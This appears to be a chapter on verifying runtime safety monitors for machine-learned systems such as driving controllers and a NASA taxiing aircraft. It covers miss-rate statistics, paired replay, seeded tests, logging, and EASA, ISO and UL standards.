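A monitor that misses 1% of demands has less than a 5% chance of handling 299 independent demands without a miss. If a monitor does handle 299 without a miss, engineers therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. To claim a miss rate below $p$ with the same confidence, they need roughly $3/p$ demands without a miss, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

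If the monitor misses once, the testers can still support the claim, but they need 473 demands in total. After two misses, they need 628. They can't discard the first batch and start again with the same monitor. If they repair the monitor, they must start again with new demands.

A monitor that meets the target can also fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of demands is within the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a miss. Developers should therefore plan for a longer test or aim for a monitor much better than the target.

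The calculation depends on the tests being independent. If the testers film 30 scenes and make ten slightly different versions of each, they have 300 tests but perhaps only 30 independent demands. Thirty clean results support a claim that the monitor fails on fewer than about 9.5% of demands.

The demands must also resemble those the monitor will meet in use, which is difficult when real demands are rare. If the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, collecting 299 real demands would take about three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would need a year and a half, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the controller. Testers therefore have to stage most demands, and the 1% figure applies to the mix they staged.

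Even a representative sample can leave out the worst cases. If one demand in 500 involves a child running out from behind a van, a random sample of 299 demands has a 55% chance of including no such child. A developer who wants to claim a low miss rate for children needs a separate count of demands involving children.

Test cases from past failures are realistic, but they are weak evidence of a monitor's miss rate. Engineers have usually already adjusted the monitor to handle them, so a clean result shows little more than that the repairs worked. The collection also leaves out misses that nobody noticed because no crash followed. And the cases come from older controllers, which may fail in different situations from the current one. Suppose pedestrians in rain make up 10% of the collected cases but half of the current controller's failures. A monitor that misses 5% of these cases and 0.2% of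 the rest will miss 0.7% of the collection but 2.6% of the failures on the road. Past failures are still worth keeping as a minimum test that every new version of the monitor must pass.

### Running the same drive twice

To measure a monitor's coverage, testers need to know what would have happened without it. They can rarely find this out on a real road, because once the monitor has braked the car, nobody knows whether the controller would have braked a moment later. In simulation, testers can find out using paired replay, which runs the same drive with and without the monitor.

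Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor's coverage can fall as a learned driver improves. They recorded the starting conditions and every action of the controller so that they could reproduce each drive exactly. They gave the monitor the two seconds before each crash to brake, a window they based on the car's top speed, the reaction time and the braking distance. They reran the simulation instead of only feeding the monitor the recorded lidar data, so the test covered the braking as well as the alarm.

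Under the two-second limit, an alarm 2.5 seconds before a crash counts as false, although it might have been a correct early warning. The run ends once the car has avoided the collision, so the test can't show whether the car would have hit the same obstacle after starting again.

This set-up left out crashes that the monitor causes. To find them, a developer can add traffic behind the vehicle and let the monitor brake at any time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drives end in a crash without the monitor. With it, 45 of those 50 end safely, but three previously uneventful drives end in a crash. Coverage is 90%, but crashes fall only from 50 to 8, or by 84%. Someone who compared only the totals would not learn that the monitor had caused three of the eight.

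The version with the two-second limit is still needed, because it keeps the monitor from getting credit for lucky false alarms.

### Checking a monitor that seldom acts

A monitor that passed every test may stop working months later without anyone noticing. The heartbeat described earlier shows that the monitor's program is running. The part of the program that looks for obstacles has to send it, because a heartbeat sent by a separate routine may continue after detection has stopped.

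Whether the monitor can still detect anything is a different matter, and that takes a seeded test, a planted case to which the correct response is known. How often to run one depends on how often the monitor breaks without warning. If it does so at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the tests are $T$ hours apart, a broken monitor goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours on average. The share of time in which the car has no working monitor is then roughly

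$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the monitor is tested after every ten hours of driving, the share is 0.05%. If the monitor is tested once a year, or every 2,000 hours, the share is about 10%, far above the 1% that the developers worked to demonstrate.

While parked, the car adds an artificial obstacle to its monitor's input, which tests the program but not the lidar. A board at a known distance from the depot gate would also reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor.

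Seeded tests can also help estimate how many real cases a monitor misses. Suppose the accounts department plants 50 false invoices among the real ones. The monitor catches 45 of them, or 90%, along with 18 real frauds. If real frauds are as hard to detect as planted ones, there were about 20, and the monitor missed two. Fifty invoices is a small sample, so the true number could easily be anywhere from one to five. The estimate will also be too low if the planted invoices are cruder than real frauds, so someone other than the monitor's developers should write them and keep changing them.

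### What to repeat after a change

A change to one part can invalidate tests of another, as it does when a retrained controller changes the monitor's coverage. Not every earlier result is lost, however:

| What changed | What to repeat | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The primary model | Fault injection, paired replay with newly recorded drives, the whole chain | Tests of the monitor alone, unless it uses the model's internals or learned from its errors |
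| The monitor or its threshold | Tests of the monitor alone and of its own failures, paired replay, the whole chain | Recorded drives of the primary system without the monitor |
| The environment, such as a new city or season | Tests of the monitor alone and paired replay in the new conditions, the supervisor's part | Tests with a stopped program or a wrong clock |
| The fallback or the staff | The whole chain, including response times | Tests of detection |

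Vardal and colleagues' road-sign monitor shows why the exception in the first row matters. The monitor was trained to predict when one particular classifier becomes inaccurate, so replacing that classifier makes the monitor's training labels out of date. Their change process therefore includes recreating the monitor.

Changing the model less often can reduce this work. In a 2025 notice, the UK's Military Aviation Authority recommends that early machine-learned models in aircraft stay fixed in use. But the world around a fixed model still changes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works on detecting such changes. Correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so developers look for shifts in the model's inputs or outputs instead. These signals miss some important changes. For example, if fraudsters learn to copy the layout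 of honest invoices, the inputs look the same, but the layout no longer helps identify fraud.

### What to record in use

Developers can't find missed detections in a log that contains only alarms. In its machine learning guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommends that recording start automatically, no later than the AI system itself. The recording should contain enough data to establish when and how badly the system departed from its expected behaviour, and which inputs and outputs came before. The developer can then look for slow trends as well as single failures. Unlike data for everyday monitoring, data for accident investigators must also survive a crash.

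For a monitor, the most useful entries are:

- every alarm, with the reading that caused it and a later judgement of whether it was right;
- every override, meaning that a person dismissed an alarm or stopped the system when the monitor had not;
- near misses without an alarm, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at 40 km/h, which are the best place to look for missed detections;
- the time from each alarm to the safe state;
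- the number of days without any alarm.

A long period without alarms may mean that the primary system has improved or that the monitor has stopped detecting problems. If a monitor normally raises alarms at random, on average once every five days, there is only a 5% chance of 15 quiet days in a row and a 1% chance of 23. The company could run an extra seeded test after 15 quiet days, which would take little effort and seldom be needed.

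### What the standards require

In the second issue of its guidance, from March 2024, EASA says a system should detect when its inputs leave the stated operating conditions, when its outputs leave the expected performance limits, and when its confidence in an answer is too low. Developers must also decide whether the remaining risk requires an extra layer of protection, such as an output monitor with a traditional backup. This layer can make up for incomplete evidence about how the model learned or why it gives its answers, but not for a missing safety assessment. If the safety argument depends on two parts being independent, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated.

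For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in parts that require either of the two highest assurance levels. The restriction applies to the learned part, so it does not by itself rule out the arrangement Littlewood and Rushby analysed, in which a conventional monitor built to the highest level checks a less critical component.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, is more cautious about the signals EASA wants. It warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability, and advises against relying heavily on monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can reconcile the two positions by measuring these signals but claiming no safety benefit from them until tests show how many errors they catch. Adelard lists the requirements for monitoring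 autonomous AI systems as a subject that still needs research.

EASA's guidance is not yet binding, and it is still changing. On 3 June 2026, the agency proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA had separately proposed formal specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Both were still proposals in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). A further proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The industry's own standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, was a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) limited its first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use.

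For road vehicles, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. As BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* explains, the specification covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults in the vehicle's AI elements. It therefore starts from the effect of an AI error on the vehicle, while EASA also prescribes what the system should monitor.

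UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), is organized around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular kind of monitor, but a developer who relies on one must justify doing so and track measurements in use that would show if the argument was no longer true.

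The international work on functional safety and AI applies across industries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. It distinguishes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment from safety functions that contain AI. The braking monitor is an example of the first, and a vision-language model used as a monitor is an example of the second. A later specification, TS 22440, is to set requirements, and its planned scope keeps the same distinction, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC lists the part with worked examples as still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

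None of these documents sets a single miss rate that every monitor must achieve, so the developer has to derive one from the hazard and defend it.

### NASA's runway tests

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a NASA study by He and Schumann, shows how tests can produce both evidence for EASA's objectives and rules for a monitor. The study examined a pilotless aircraft that taxis down a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers. The researchers tested two trained networks in a flight simulator.

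Each run took about three minutes, so there was no time to try every combination of conditions. The software built a statistical model of the results so far and used it to choose the next run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the runs are not a random sample of taxiing, so the 299-demand calculation doesn't apply to them.

He and Schumann worked from EASA's first guidance, of 2021, and list its objectives without assigning each test to one. A reasonable match is:

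| EASA's objective in 2021 | Test | Result | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the range of inputs (DM-03) | Taxi at different times of day | A network trained on images from 9 a.m. did best around noon and failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| Evaluate the trained model (LM-09) | Compare each network's estimates with the true position | Each network was more accurate on a different side of the centreline | Use the better network for each side |
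| Assess the safety of the system (SA-02) | Start from different positions and angles | From some starts, the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet from the line | Start only inside the safe region |
| Provide extra protection (SRM-02) | Put simulated dirt on different parts of the lens | The better network failed when dirt covered a few critical places, while the other was less sensitive | Change networks when dirt covers those places |

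The dirt test is a good example of fault injection because the designers could use its result to decide when the monitor should switch. A general finding that dirt reduces accuracy would not have been enough for that. The time limit is less convincing, since performance had already begun to drop after 2 p.m.

The monitor also checks that the network's output doesn't freeze or jump about, and that it doesn't show the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback takes over. Another rule prevents repeated switching.

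The ten-second rule has a weakness, which is that it uses the network's own estimates of position and heading. If those estimates put the aircraft on the centreline while it is rolling towards the grass, the rule will not trigger. Injecting a constant error into the network's output would expose this, but He and Schumann don't describe such a test. Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration avoided the problem by estimating the position separately, from GPS and other sources.

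He and Schumann also don't report how often the finished monitor missed a needed intervention or made a needless one, and they report no test with a person. Their study examines the primary system thoroughly and derives sensible rules from the results. An assessor would still need tests of those rules, the monitor's own failures and the whole chain.

### What an assessor should ask

EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the person's expected role is realistic. For a monitor, the questions can be more specific:

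| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What must the monitor detect, and under what conditions? | A list of hazards and limits, with tests on both sides of each limit | An overall accuracy score |
| How often does it miss a demand? | A count of independent demands for each serious hazard, with the origin of every case | A clean result on past failures |
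| How many of the primary system's failures does it avert? | Paired replay with the version now in service | Coverage measured on an earlier version |
| What harm does it cause? | False alarms per hour of ordinary use, and replays with following traffic | Tests that contain only hazards |
| What could defeat both systems at once? | Joint misses sorted by conditions, and injected faults in shared parts | A statement that separate teams built them |
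| Does the response finish in time? | The slowest measured time to the safe state, compared with the time budget | The average time |
| What happens when the monitor itself fails? | Recordings of tests with a stopped program, stale data and a wrong clock | A diagram that includes a heartbeat |
| Can the supervisor do the job? | Results of planted cases on ordinary shifts, including the slowest responses | Training certificates |
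| Does the monitor still work today? | Recent seeded tests, and an explanation for any long period without alarms | A year without accidents |
| Do the results apply to the system in use? | A record that links every installed version to its own tests | A promise to review the system every year |
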